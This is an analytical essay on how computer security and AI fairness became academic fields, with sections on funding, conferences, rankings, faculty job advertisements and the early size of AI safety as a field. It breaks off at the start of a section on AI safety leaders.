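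*White House admits it used keywords* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that federal agencies ended more than a thousand grants at the University of California, and later admitted choosing some of them by searching for keywords related to diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19. Fairness research was probably more exposed to this method than most of computing, since it is hard to describe a project on biased hiring software without mentioning gender or race. Theoretical work that referred only to "groups" might not have been flagged.

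Researchers at the University of California sued, and lower courts ordered the government to restore roughly $1 billion in grants, according to LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The dispute could continue because the order left in place is preliminary, according to News Made Clear's *US Supreme Court leaves protection for California research grants in place* (2026). The case concerned only University of California researchers, so the order does not protect researchers at other universities.

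*New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross 2026) reports that in April 2026 the NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, including two that it had terminated in 2025 and a court had restored. The NSF alleged that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding, but the researchers said they had received none. The grants covered a wide range of subjects, and Ross suspected that the government was targeting the university for its success in court. Suspensions do not appear in public grant records, and as of May 2026 the NSF had not updated its list of terminated grants for almost a year, so any count of lost fairness grants would be incomplete.

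Courts have also been reluctant to make agencies pay. In August 2026, a federal appeals court blocked a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but said agencies could not be forced to pay the money out, according to *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026).

Fairness researchers may have lost more from the shortage of new grants than from the termination of existing ones. Ross wrote that the number of new science grants had "slowed to a trickle" by May 2026. The NSF has archived its programme with Amazon. If the last awards, made in 2022, ran for three years, they were due to end around 2025 whatever the government did, and their holders would normally have applied for other funding. TRAILS gave out about a third less in small grants in 2026 than in 2025, but it may just have had less of its original $20 million left.

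### How each kind of money ends

Grants often pay for people who have no other salary, so those people suffer first when a grant ends early. Westword reported that the government cut $88,000 from a University of Denver project in its final year. The project's postdoc lost her contract immediately, and the fourteen students in a course she taught risked not graduating that June. The project was about social movements, but fairness groups depend on grants in the same way. There are no figures for how many fairness students or postdocs have lost their pay since 2025.

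An endowed chair lasts much longer than a grant. A donor gives the university a large sum, and the university invests it and spends only a small part each year. If a professor costs $200,000 a year and the university can spend 4 per cent of the fund, a chair needs $5 million. The $20 million that the NSF and Amazon promised would have endowed four chairs. The grants supported far more people while they lasted, but the chairs would still be there in 2050, and neither a company nor a new president could easily take the money back. If the donor's terms are loose, though, a university could fill a chair in "AI and society" with someone who works on something else, as MIT could with its posts in the social and ethical implications of computing.

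No outside funder can cancel a faculty position. A field risks losing the position when the professor leaves, which happens about once in 20 years, while a three-year grant has to be replaced about seven times in that period. But the position protects the professor more than the subject, because many fairness professors came from theory, statistics or law and can return to their old topics if the money for fairness disappears.

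Assistant professors have less protection, because they must usually win grants to get tenure. Someone who joined a department in 2022 and lost an NSF award in 2025 would normally come up for tenure around 2028, probably with fewer students and papers than planned.

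## How did each field's conferences come to count for hiring and tenure?

Most of the people who vote on tenure cannot judge a candidate's papers themselves, so they give a lot of weight to where the papers appeared. They know some conferences by name and can look up how many submissions a conference rejects. Since 1980, security researchers have been building conferences that these voters respect, while fairness researchers have been doing so only since 2018.

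### Why computing counts conferences

In most disciplines, researchers present early work at conferences and publish the finished version in a journal. Computer scientists send finished papers to conferences, where reviewers assess them and organisers publish the accepted ones as proceedings. The organisers of FAccT, the main fairness conference, tell authors from other disciplines that computer scientists consider such proceedings as rigorous as journals. Conferences are also faster. Authors who submitted papers to FAccT by 13 January 2026 had final decisions by 15 April, whereas a journal can take a year or more, which is a long time for someone who comes up for tenure in their sixth year.

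The acceptance rate is the easiest sign of quality for an outsider to check. FAccT accepted 26.8 per cent of 812 submissions in 2025. CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, accepted 25.3 per cent of 6,730 in 2026. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted 25.8 per cent for its main programme in 2024, according to its *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs*. From these figures, a committee could reasonably conclude that FAccT is about as selective as the other two.

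But the rate also depends on who submits and how many papers the organisers want. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of 496 position papers, which argue for a view, and attributed the low rate partly to how it had chosen to run the pilot. *Some shortcomings of CSRankings* (Fournier-Viger) notes that two leading robotics conferences accept about 43 and 49 per cent of submissions. A committee that compared a roboticist with a fairness researcher by acceptance rates alone would be misled.

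Some departments and associations keep lists of approved or ranked conferences. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* lists the outlets the department considers acceptable for research in each area. CORE, an Australasian ranking of computing conferences, considers where leading researchers publish. CORE's *Data Comparator 203* names 20 experts and counts 27 papers that six of them published at one specialised security symposium over ten years. A new field has few established experts to count, so its conferences will look weak by this method even if their papers are good.

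### Security's main conferences

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy began in 1980, and CRYPTO, the main cryptography conference, began in 1981. Three other general security conferences followed: USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). *A Data-Driven Reflection on 36 years of Security and Privacy Research* covers CCS and USENIX Security from 1993 and NDSS from 1997, though USENIX Security and NDSS had both held earlier meetings.

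The newer conferences gave researchers more places to publish practical work. Spafford and Kim, for example, published their paper on Tripwire at CCS in 1994, after the field's main conference had rejected it.

Davide Balzarotti, a professor at the French research institute EURECOM, has tracked the four general conferences since 2015. According to EURECOM's *System Security Circus* (2022), they received 400 submissions in 2000, 3,000 in 2020 and 3,908 in 2022. Published papers rose tenfold, from 122 in 2007 to 1,221 in 2025, according to Payer's *An overview of the Systems Circus*. The number of authors rose almost thirteenfold, by about 15 per cent a year.

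The number of security professors has probably grown much more slowly than that. The average paper had about 3.4 authors in 2007 and 5.3 in 2025, and many of the extra authors were probably students or company researchers. The 50 most prolific authors increased their output from 2.3 papers a year each to 8.5. Much of the growth also came from outside the United States. Until 2014 the ten institutions with the most papers were all American, but by 2022 half were not, and CISPA, the German centre, had the most papers.

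In 2022, only 4 per cent of papers accepted at these conferences came from teams in which nobody had published there before. A professor who switches to security from another field may therefore do better with a collaborator who already works in it, although the figure does not show how many teams of newcomers submitted papers and were rejected.

In 1997 security graduates doubted that tenure committees would value practical work. By 2019 universities were using security conferences in their publicity. In CASA's *HGI number 1 in Europe in the computer security ranking 2019*, a German research institute announced that it ranked first in Europe and thirteenth in the world for security papers, 87 of them at the top four conferences.

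### From a workshop to FAccT

Fairness followed a common route for new topics in computing, which start in workshops and move to conferences. Most workshops are small and carry little weight at tenure, but some grow into conferences. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (Blackburn, McKinley and Xie, 2019) covers meetings sponsored by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists. From 1990 to 2012, the number of these conferences grew by 6.8 per cent a year and the number of workshops by 21.3 per cent.

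The workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) began in 2014, two years before the COMPAS investigation. In February 2018 its community helped start a separate conference, then called FAT\* and now FAccT, at New York University's law school. In a press release a few weeks earlier, the organizers announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and said they expected more than 450 people. One of the two prize-winning papers, by Chouldechova and colleagues, examined a program that helped child protection staff in Pennsylvania decide which calls to investigate.

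The conference joined ACM in 2019. Until then its proceedings had appeared in a machine learning series, according to dblp's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)*. ACM's name probably helped with hiring and tenure committees, since ACM also publishes CCS, CHI and many other conferences that computer scientists already know.

FAccT, which took that name just after its 2020 meeting, included lawyers and social scientists from early on. Its 2019 committee list has a track for law, policy and critical analysis. *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (Shin, 2020) reports that the organisers set up separate tracks in 2020 for legal scholarship and for the social sciences and humanities. They also added sessions for criticising the field itself, open to people outside universities. Shin, who had attended every year, welcomed the changes but thought eight minutes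 was too short for a talk to an audience from so many disciplines.

Legal scholars and philosophers have an extra difficulty, because their tenure committees expect articles in journals or law reviews, which may refuse work already published elsewhere. FAccT therefore lets authors present a paper and publish only its abstract. In 2025, just 11 of the 218 accepted papers appeared only as abstracts.

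| Year | Papers at top security conferences | Papers accepted at FAccT |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 122 | none |
| 2012 | 218 | none |
| 2018 | 369 | 17 |
| 2025 | 1,221 | 218 |
| 2026 | 880 by early November | 325 |

FAccT accepted as many papers in 2025 as the top security conferences published in 2012. Attendance seems to have grown far less than the number of papers. The 2019 meeting drew more than 500 people, and ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) puts expected attendance at the 2025 meeting at "more than 500".

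FAccT (2026), held in Montreal in June, received 985 submissions, another record. It accepted 33 per cent of them, up from 24.1 per cent two years earlier. The organisers attribute the increase to better papers and a new procedure that lets authors revise and resubmit. They accepted 109 papers outright and asked for changes to 304 others, of which they then accepted 216, for a total of 325. At the 2025 rate, they would have accepted about 264.

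The number of reviewers has not kept up, falling from almost 700 in 2025 to 640 in 2026, and the organisers admit that some reviews lacked detail.

Fairness researchers have other outlets too. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which ACM organises with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), also began in 2018. The Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), a smaller meeting for theorists, followed in 2020.

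### What FAccT published in its first four years

Laufer and colleagues studied what this new conference published. They labelled 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 by topic, method and discipline, and used software to group papers by their vocabulary and the papers they cited. They also used the survey that 60 people answered.

Fairness featured in 69 per cent of the papers, and transparency and accountability in 26 per cent each, though a paper could count under more than one topic. About 61 per cent of the papers were in science or technology, 30 per cent in the humanities, social sciences or arts, and 10 per cent in law. Most fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between groups, and few considered whether the procedure behind a decision was fair. Papers on accountability mostly proposed audits and industry standards instead of regulation. Of the 75 papers that relied on an existing dataset,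 13 used the COMPAS records.

The survey respondents gave FAccT 3.95 out of 5 for exposing its members to other disciplines. They were less happy with its reviewing, giving an average of 3.11 when asked how the reviewers' varied backgrounds had affected quality. A reviewer from another discipline may be unable to check a proof, or may find a legal argument imprecise by engineering standards. Several respondents suggested that specialists should review papers in their own discipline, though one said this would divide the conference into silos.

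Some survey respondents thought associating with FAccT could be risky for junior researchers. Others objected to its industry ties, which the conference later addressed in its sponsorship policy. But only 6.5 per cent of the people contacted replied, and they may have had stronger opinions than the rest. The survey also did not collect tenure committees' views of FAccT.

### What CSRankings counts

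CSRankings, a website run by the computer scientist Emery Berger, ranks university departments by their papers at selective conferences. Its main audience is prospective doctoral students. According to its *FAQ*, it lists only "the very top conferences" in each area. It includes an area only if at least 50 major US research universities have published at that area's top conferences in the past ten years.

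Security does well under these rules. In July 2026, CSRankings had a security area with CCS, IEEE Security and Privacy and USENIX Security. It listed NDSS slightly apart, as it does with conferences it leaves out of the default count. CRYPTO was in a separate cryptography area. Fairness had no area, and FAccT was not among the interdisciplinary conferences, which included CHI. FAccT did not seem to count in any of the AI areas either.

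FAccT might now meet the threshold of 50 universities, but nobody seems to have published a count. CSRankings also bases nearly all its areas on ACM's special interest groups, and none of them is devoted to fairness.

A department's overall score depends on its results in every area:

Score = [(a₁ + 1) × (a₂ + 1) × … × (aₙ + 1)]^(1/n)

Here n is the number of areas and a₁ is the department's credit in the first area, a₂ in the second, and so on. Each paper is worth 1, split equally among its authors. Suppose a ranking has only two areas, and a department has 19 points in machine learning and 1 in security. Its score is √(20 × 2), or 6.3. It then hires someone with ten papers that each have five authors, which adds 2 points:

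- If the papers are in machine learning, the score rises to 6.6.
- If they are in security, it rises to 8.9.
- If they all appeared at FAccT, it stays at 6.3.

With the full list of areas, the changes would be much smaller, but a department would still gain most by hiring in a listed area where it is weak. The gain would be immediate, because CSRankings credits all of a professor's past papers to their current employer, as EURECOM explains. A department head can use this to argue to the dean for hiring a security professor, but can do the same for a fairness professor only if the candidate also publishes at listed conferences. CSRankings doesn't count a fairness scholar in a law school unless they can supervise computer science PhD students on their own.

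There is no good evidence on how often rankings decide a hire. Referees' letters and teaching needs may well matter more, and an excellent candidate can explain what FAccT is. When CSRankings omits a conference, candidates who publish there lose one argument in their favor. This would matter most when a committee is choosing between two strong finalists or has no member who knows the field.

Researchers in listed fields have complaints too. *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017) warns that dividing credit by the number of authors favours theory over building systems, which usually takes a larger team. A security professor who does both would have a reason to drop the systems work. Blackburn and colleagues advise hiring committees not to divide credit this way, because they found that papers at top conferences tend to have more authors.

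Removing a conference from a ranking can make a whole field less visible. After CSRankings dropped KDD, the main data mining conference, Fournier-Viger complained in a piece titled *CSRankings* that data mining had almost disappeared from the ranking. The site's defence is that it must list only conferences of similar size, selectivity and influence, or departments could raise their rank by publishing at easier ones. That rule is sensible for ranking departments, but it makes it harder for a new conference to catch up.

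### A conference of one's own

A separate conference gives a field reviewers who understand its questions. A paper on why courts should not use risk scores at all would have trouble getting into a machine learning conference, where reviewers look for better algorithms. A separate conference also brings together people who might hire one another or write one another's tenure letters. Without it, a lawyer and a theorist who both work on bail would rarely meet.

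A separate conference may lead computer scientists outside the field to stop paying attention to it. One respondent to the FAccT survey worried that the conference would isolate people who care about values from the rest of computing. A fairness paper at NeurIPS reaches thousands of machine learning researchers, some of whom may then switch to the subject, and hiring committees already know the venue. A separate conference can also become narrow, as security's did when military problems dominated its reviewing.

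A computer scientist who wants a faculty job is probably safest publishing both at older conferences and at the field's own. Technical results can go to a machine learning or theory conference, where they count in CSRankings, and work with lawyers or sociologists can go to FAccT. Someone whose research is entirely interdisciplinary can't split it so easily. A separate conference is more valuable to them, though committees may take years to treat it like the older ones.

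### Where AI safety researchers publish

AI safety has smaller conferences of its own, but much of its research already appears at established ones. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) began in 2023 and covers safety, privacy, fairness and attacks on AI systems. It held its fourth meeting in 2026, five years after FAccT held its fourth in 2021. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. CSRankings has no area for AI safety, and SaTML is not among its security conferences.

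The large AI conferences have also added venues for safety research. NeurIPS hosted a workshop on machine learning safety in 2022. AAAI's annual conference added a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and, in 2025, another on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Track papers appear in the main proceedings, so a tenure committee can give them the same credit as any other paper there, whereas workshop papers usually count for much less.

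Some security conferences publish work related to AI safety. At IEEE Security and Privacy in 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed how small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, even when the network has a defence against such changes. Their paper had 9,843 citations by September 2024, the most of any paper in *Top-100 Security Papers*, which covers 1980 to 2024. Someone who studies attacks on language models can therefore build a record that a security hiring committee recognises.

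FAccT is open to some AI safety research. Its 2026 call for papers invites "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" and work on value alignment, but it excludes papers that don't engage deeply with society and those about "purely hypothetical concerns". An interview study of how a hospital tests its AI tools would fit well, while a mathematical argument that some future system might deceive its makers would probably need another venue.

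AI safety has less need of its own conference than fairness did. A paper on why a model misbehaves can appear at NeurIPS, where it counts as machine learning research in CSRankings and in a tenure file. Researchers who work on law and policy have fewer venues that count this way, and even the technical papers do little to show a department that AI safety is a field it might hire in.

### When AI can write the papers

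All these ways of judging researchers assume that a good paper takes a lot of work from its named authors. In 2026 AI greatly weakened that assumption. FAccT began to require authors to state how they had used AI. The ACM rules in force at the submission deadline let them use language models to correct grammar or summarise, if they said so, but not to write the text. Some reviewers suspected that authors had broken the rules, and these reviewers spent time on enforcement instead of reviewing the research. The organisers asked their successors for a systematic way to handle such cases.

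STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, took a different approach for 2027. It lets both authors and reviewers use AI, as its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). But it limits each author to five submissions, publishes the submissions with their authors' names, and asks for a video of an author explaining the work. The committee was concerned that people could now write papers on important problems without understanding them.

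STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier years. If the conference accepts its usual number of papers, its acceptance rate will halve, and a committee could mistake this for a rise in quality.

Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty to change hiring as well. Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. A student would then gain little from a long list of AI-written papers.

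This could help candidates from new fields, since a committee that reads three papers closely relies less on conference prestige. But someone on the committee must be able to question the candidate about the papers. A department with several security professors can do that easily. One that has never hired in fairness or AI safety would need to bring in an outside expert or go back to counting papers at conferences it knows.

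## Why do computing departments advertise more jobs in security than in fairness?

In autumn 2023, about 18 per cent of the tenure-track computer science jobs advertised with a preferred area were in security, while no topic connected with fairness reached 1 per cent. The figures come from Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute who began counting these advertisements in 2014. Security probably leads mainly because students and employers want courses in it and departments need people to teach them. Grants and security's established place in computer science also help, but they fit the pattern of advertisements less well.

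### How Wills counts a job

*Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2023) covers posts starting in 2024. Wills searched four job sites and a computing teachers' mailing list for advertisements that appeared between August and mid-November. He included departments that cover computer science and award at least a bachelor's degree in it, and excluded posts for lecturers, teaching professors and heads of department. This gave him 423 institutions, 396 of them in the United States.

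A fifth of these institutions did not say how many people they wanted to hire. Wills had found in earlier surveys that "multiple positions" usually meant about four posts at the 100 top-ranked American graduate schools and three elsewhere, so he used those numbers for them. The total came to 879 posts (his abstract gives 865), and the advertisements named preferred areas for 640 of them.

He then divided each post equally among the topics in its advertisement. A post for security alone counts as one security post, while a post that lists security, robotics, machine learning and human-computer interaction counts as a quarter of a post for each. An advertisement from Wentworth Institute of Technology for someone to teach applied AI lists 13 areas, including "responsible/ethical AI", so it would add a thirteenth of a post to that topic.

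Security accounted for 13 per cent of all mentions but 18 per cent of posts. Each mention of security corresponded to about 0.6 of a post, compared with 0.4 for AI and 0.3 for systems and networking. Departments that wanted a security professor were more likely to want someone in that field alone than departments hiring in the other two areas.

Wills sorted the topics into 16 areas. His security area, which includes privacy, cryptography and forensics, came to about 115 posts. Fairness has no area of its own. He put six related topics under three other areas: "AI ethics/fairness/explainability" and "responsible AI" under AI, ethics and social implications under miscellaneous computing, and equity and social justice under interdisciplinary subjects. None of the six reached 1 per cent of mentions or of posts, though computer games and introductory computer science did. Together, the six therefore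 had fewer than 39 posts, at most about a third of security's total.

The count leaves out posts in information schools, law schools and philosophy departments, where many fairness scholars work. It would miss the two posts that MIT's management school and economics department advertised in 2024. But it also leaves out some security posts. Florida State University's School of Information, for example, advertised for an assistant professor of cybersecurity through iSchools, an association of information schools, and Wills noticed advertisements from separate cybersecurity departments. The totals for fairness and security would be equal only if departments outside his count advertised over 75 more posts in fairness than in security that autumn, which seems unlikely.

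### Ten years of advertisements

In the first edition of his study, for posts starting in 2015, Wills covered 223 institutions and found the greatest demand in big data, security, and systems and networking. He counted 267 institutions for 2016, 394 for 2020 and 437 for 2023, when those institutions wanted to hire close to 1,000 people in total.

Departments advertised more security posts mostly because they were looking for more computing professors overall. The number of American bachelor's degrees in computer science rose from about 56,000 in 2014 to 122,000 in 2024, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. Security's share of the posts stayed at roughly a fifth. It was 20 per cent in 2018, according to the Computing Research Association (CRA), and 18 per cent in both 2019 and 2024.

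Academic Jobs' *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education* reports 588 tenure-track posts at 311 institutions for 2026, down 33 per cent since 2024. Of these, 29 per cent were in AI and 21 per cent in security. The article does not name its source, but the figures are probably Wills's, because the fall from his 879 posts to 588 is also 33 per cent.

The number of AI and technology posts almost certainly fell, although their shares rose and Academic Jobs said they "bucked the trend". If the shares apply to all posts, including those with no stated area, then between 2024 and 2026 security posts fell by about 22 per cent, AI posts by about 8 per cent, and posts in all other areas combined by about 45 per cent. Departments with less money cut security less than most subjects, which suggests that they consider it hard to do without.

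### Security's share of doctorates

Doctorate counts also show how much of security's growth was specific to security rather than part of computing's overall growth. The later figures below come from the Taulbee Survey, as reported in CRA's *Taulbee In-Depth* and *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2019* (Wills, 2019).

| Period | Security PhDs | All computing PhDs | Security's share |
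|---|---|---|---|
| Five years to 1997 (four centres only) | 16 | about 5,500 | 0.3% |
| 2008–2011 | 287 | 7,178 | 4.0% |
| 2018 | 114 | 1,787 | 6.4% |

Security's share rises almost fourteenfold from the first row to the second, but much of that increase arises because the first row counts only Spafford's four centres, while the second counts doctoral departments in general. If the national total in the 1990s was as high as 96, the share was 1.7 per cent then and only slightly more than doubled by 2008–2011.

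The later figures also have problems. The survey does not define its specialties, so a department might report a cryptographer under theory. Many graduates' specialties are recorded as "other" or unknown, about a fifth of the total in 2008–2011. CRA leaves these graduates out when it calculates shares, which raises security's share from 4.0 to 5.2 per cent.

It is unclear whether security's share of computing doctorates has grown since then. Departments awarded about 1,800 computing doctorates a year both in 2008–2011 and in 2018, so growth in computing overall cannot explain why the number in security rose from an average of 72 a year to 114. But Wills had put security's share at only 4 per cent in his previous study. With numbers this small, a good year at a few large departments, or a change in how they label their graduates, could account for the difference.

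This calculation can't be done for fairness, because the Taulbee Survey has no category for it. A new PhD in fairness could be counted under AI, theory, human-computer interaction, social computing or "other".

### Courses that need a teacher

A cybersecurity degree needs courses in subjects such as cryptography, network security and forensics, and one person can rarely teach them all. Fairness often takes up a few weeks of a machine learning course, or part of an ethics course that a philosopher or a lecturer can teach. If teaching needs drive hiring, security's lead over fairness in advertised jobs should be largest at universities where professors mainly teach.

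In advertisements for 2024 posts, AI had the largest share at universities that award computing doctorates, with security second. Security came first at institutions where the highest computing degree is a bachelor's or master's, and it had more than a quarter of the posts at the public ones. There are many such institutions. According to *A Better Understanding of the Faculty Educating Computer Science Students* (Wills, 2024), research universities with computer science doctorates award about half of American bachelor's degrees in the subject but make up less than 15 per cent of the institutions that award them. More than 800 institutions without such doctorates awarded over 50,000 bachelor's degrees in two years.

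Actual hiring gives a less tidy picture. In 2019 Wills surveyed institutions that had advertised posts, and 147 replied. They had tried to fill 355 posts and filled 267, of which 42 went to people in security:

| Highest computing degree | All hires | Security hires | Security's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD, top-100 department | 117 | 15 | 13% |
| PhD, other department | 54 | 7 | 13% |
| Master's | 45 | 18 | 40% |
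| Bachelor's | 51 | 2 | 4% |

The teaching explanation fits the master's universities very well, but not the bachelor's colleges. The colleges may have wanted security professors and failed to get them, since about a quarter of them hired nobody that year. Or they may have needed someone who could teach several subjects, because most had only one post to fill. Demand for security professors was concentrated in public institutions. Among institutions that don't award computing doctorates, public ones made 16 of their 39 hires in security, compared with 4 of 54 at private ones.

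These figures also show a limit on how much teaching demand can help a research field. Almost half of the security professors (20 of 42) went to institutions that do not award computing doctorates. They taught many students there but could not train future security professors.

If teaching drives the advertisements, security posts should fall a year or two after students lose interest in the subject. According to the Computing Research Association, doctoral-level departments that reported every year enrolled 12.9 per cent fewer new bachelor's students in computer science in 2025 than in 2024, and 10.3 per cent fewer new master's students. The drop in advertisements for 2026 is weak evidence of a response, because departments placed them in the same autumn that enrolment fell, when many universities were also losing federal money. A better test would compare enrolment in each department's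 security courses with the security posts it advertised later, and finding no relation would count against the teaching explanation.

For fairness, one would look for a department that requires a large course on ethics or fairness but does not create a professorship in the subject. This could easily happen, because the department can give the course to a lecturer, whom Wills would not count.

### Grants

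The NSF has spent far more on security research than on its fairness programme with Amazon, so a department that hires in security can expect its new professor to have grants to apply for.

But research grants matter most at doctoral universities, and security's share of posts is lower there than at public master's universities. Research money cannot be the main reason master's universities hire in security, though some federal money for teaching and scholarships reaches institutions of every kind. Florida State University mentions its NSA-backed title as a Center of Academic Excellence when it recruits computer science faculty. At WPI, a one-year Defense Department grant of $204,288 supports one undergraduate and one graduate student in cybersecurity, who will then work for the Defense Department.

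A large grant does not always change what a department looks for. The University of Maryland leads TRAILS, a grant-funded institute for trustworthy AI, but its computer science department particularly encouraged candidates in cybersecurity and computer systems when it advertised several posts starting in 2026 (*Assistant Professor, Associate Professor, Professor*). One advertisement is weak evidence, and the university may be hiring fairness researchers elsewhere.

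The NSF's old records could help show whether grants led departments to create security posts. A researcher could compare departments that won Cyber Trust grants in 2004 with those whose good proposals narrowly missed funding, counting the security professors each group hired over the next ten years. If the winners hired no more than the others, the grants probably did little to create posts, though they might still have helped existing professors win tenure and train students.

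### A place inside computer science

Security has its own category in the Taulbee Survey, its own area in CSRankings and its own entry in many job advertisements. A search committee can ask for "security" and expect readers to know what it means. Someone who wants their department to hire in fairness first has to persuade colleagues that the subject belongs there and not in law or philosophy.

Data science does not fit this explanation well. It had no long-established place in computer science departments either, yet it accounted for 15 per cent of the posts that Wills's respondents advertised for 2019. Student demand seems to have been enough for departments to advertise posts under a new name. Quantum computing, which needs a lot of physics, also passed 1 per cent in the 2024 count.

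Only 6 per cent of the people hired were in data science, so what happened to those data science posts matters for fairness. AI's share, by contrast, rose from about 18 per cent of the posts sought to 26 per cent of the hires. Some departments probably advertised for data science and then described the person they hired as working on AI. Others may have found a better candidate in a different area.

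Fairness researchers could also be getting jobs through general AI posts, since many of them work on machine learning. If so, the gap in hiring is smaller than the gap in advertisements, but it is still likely to be large. The 2024 count had about 134 posts in AI. If one in ten went to someone who works mainly on fairness, that would add about 13 professors, compared with 115 posts in security.

Wills has suggested surveying newly hired professors about what they work on. If many of those in AI posts work on fairness, much of the gap would come from how departments label their jobs. If hardly any do, the gap would be real, though the reason could still be a lack of courses or money.

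### Public shocks

The 2016 COMPAS investigation brought many researchers into fairness, and a student who started a doctorate because of it could have been looking for a job by 2023. If a scandal were enough to create posts, advertisements from 2023 should show some effect, but no fairness topic reached 1 per cent. Security's share also shows little sign of being affected by particular events, since it stayed between 18 and 21 per cent in the years above.

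AI is better evidence that a single event can change what departments advertise for. Wills finished collecting advertisements for 2023 posts in mid-November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI's share that year was 18 per cent. It rose to 21 per cent a year later, the highest in the ten years the study had then covered, and had reached 29 per cent by 2026. Departments can evidently change what they ask for quite fast.

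As well as public attention, ChatGPT brought new students, company money and new uses for AI in other subjects. COMPAS gave researchers a problem to work on but did not attract students in the same way. A shock may lead departments to create posts only if it also brings students or money. A field that gained many posts soon after a scandal, with no rise in enrolment or grants, would be evidence against this.

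### Do companies take professors away or help create them?

Companies hire most new computing PhDs. Among new PhDs from American universities in 2025 whose jobs were known, 61.7 per cent went to companies and 32.2 per cent into academia, according to CRA. If the 114 security PhDs of 2018 had split in the same proportions, about 70 would have gone to companies and 37 to universities.

The 37 graduates were very few for the number of posts. Wills contacted 460 institutions that were hiring for his 2019 survey, and the 147 it covered hired 42 security professors. About 23 per cent of new professors in all fields came from tenure-track jobs elsewhere, so perhaps 10 of the 42 had moved from such jobs. The other 32 would already account for most of the 37 graduates. Universities probably filled many of the remaining posts with people from abroad, or with people whose doctorates were in subjects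 such as networks or theory. Wills concluded that demand for security professors exceeded both the supply of PhDs and the number hired. The second gap was small, as security accounted for 18 per cent of posts sought and 16 per cent of posts filled.

Pay is an obvious reason for the shortage. Department heads told Wills about competition from industry, fewer qualified applicants, and salaries so high that a new professor might earn more than colleagues who had been there for years. The problem persisted in 2025, when departments with unfilled posts blamed rejected offers more than twice as often as a lack of suitable candidates, according to CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. Wentworth expects to pay its new AI teacher between $89,042 and $106,467, while companies were offering Spafford's security PhDs almost $100,000 in 1997, not adjusted for inflation.

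But the same salaries probably help to fill security courses. Students who expect well-paid jobs in security have a reason to take several courses in it, which gives departments a reason to hire. Companies may therefore have created many of the security posts while also making them harder to fill. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but the loss of graduates probably mattered more in the 1990s, when the four centres had few students and companies were already paying well. By 2019 departments were advertising so many security posts that the field could grow even though most of its PhDs left academia.

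Recent cuts may help separate the two effects. Government Technology reported that a 2025 survey of more than 16,000 security professionals found employers were cutting staff and budgets. If the cuts last, universities should find security PhDs easier to hire almost at once, while enrolment in security courses would fall more slowly. If the number of security posts held steady long after enrolment had fallen, that would suggest company demand was never very important.

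Companies compete with universities for fairness researchers much as they do for security researchers, but their hiring creates less student demand for fairness courses. Someone with a doctorate in fair machine learning can usually leave academia for an ordinary AI job, at AI pay, and stop working on fairness. Companies do employ people to work on fairness, but apparently too few for undergraduates to plan a degree around those jobs. An AI company that hires fairness researchers for general work may increase enrollment in its local university's machine learning courses without increasing it in the fairness course.

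## What has AI safety built in universities so far?

In late 2026 AI safety probably has about 100 professors worldwide, perhaps 65 of them in the United States and Canada. Computer security was about that size in early 1997, when Spafford counted "a few score" American academics. But AI safety also has hundreds of full-time researchers in companies and nonprofits, and in October 2026 one nonprofit won more than $200 million from two governments.

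### Counting the professors

The figure of 100 is a guess based on two undated, incomplete lists. One is the *AI Existential Safety Community*, which includes 64 faculty members and is run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that opposes AI development it considers dangerous. Professors apply to join, and one reason to apply is that members can get funding for students and postdocs. A few of the 64, such as a lecturer at an observatory, are not professors in the usual sense.

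The second list, *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, comes from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and has just under 60 entries. At least six people on it are missing from the institute's list, including David Bau of Northeastern University and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University. Together the lists therefore contain between 70 and about 120 people, depending on how much they overlap. About two thirds of the 64 people on the institute's list work in the United States or Canada. The institute lists 28 of the 64 as assistant professors, so a large part of the field may still have to pass a tenure review.

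Under a broader definition of AI safety, such as the one used in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, there could be many hundreds of AI safety professors. It counts 11,829 English-language articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, about a fifth of the world's total. Seven of the ten organisations with the most articles are universities, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646. The top ten companies include Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The count evidently includes a lot of work on making ordinary machine learning reliable, and it leaves out the blog posts in which AI companies publish some of their safety research.

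Nobody seems to have counted job advertisements that name AI safety or alignment. The University of Georgia has an opening in AI security, which is a closely related field, but the department may think of it as a security job. Some AI safety researchers are probably getting jobs through general AI posts, as some fairness researchers do.

### How the leaders got their posts

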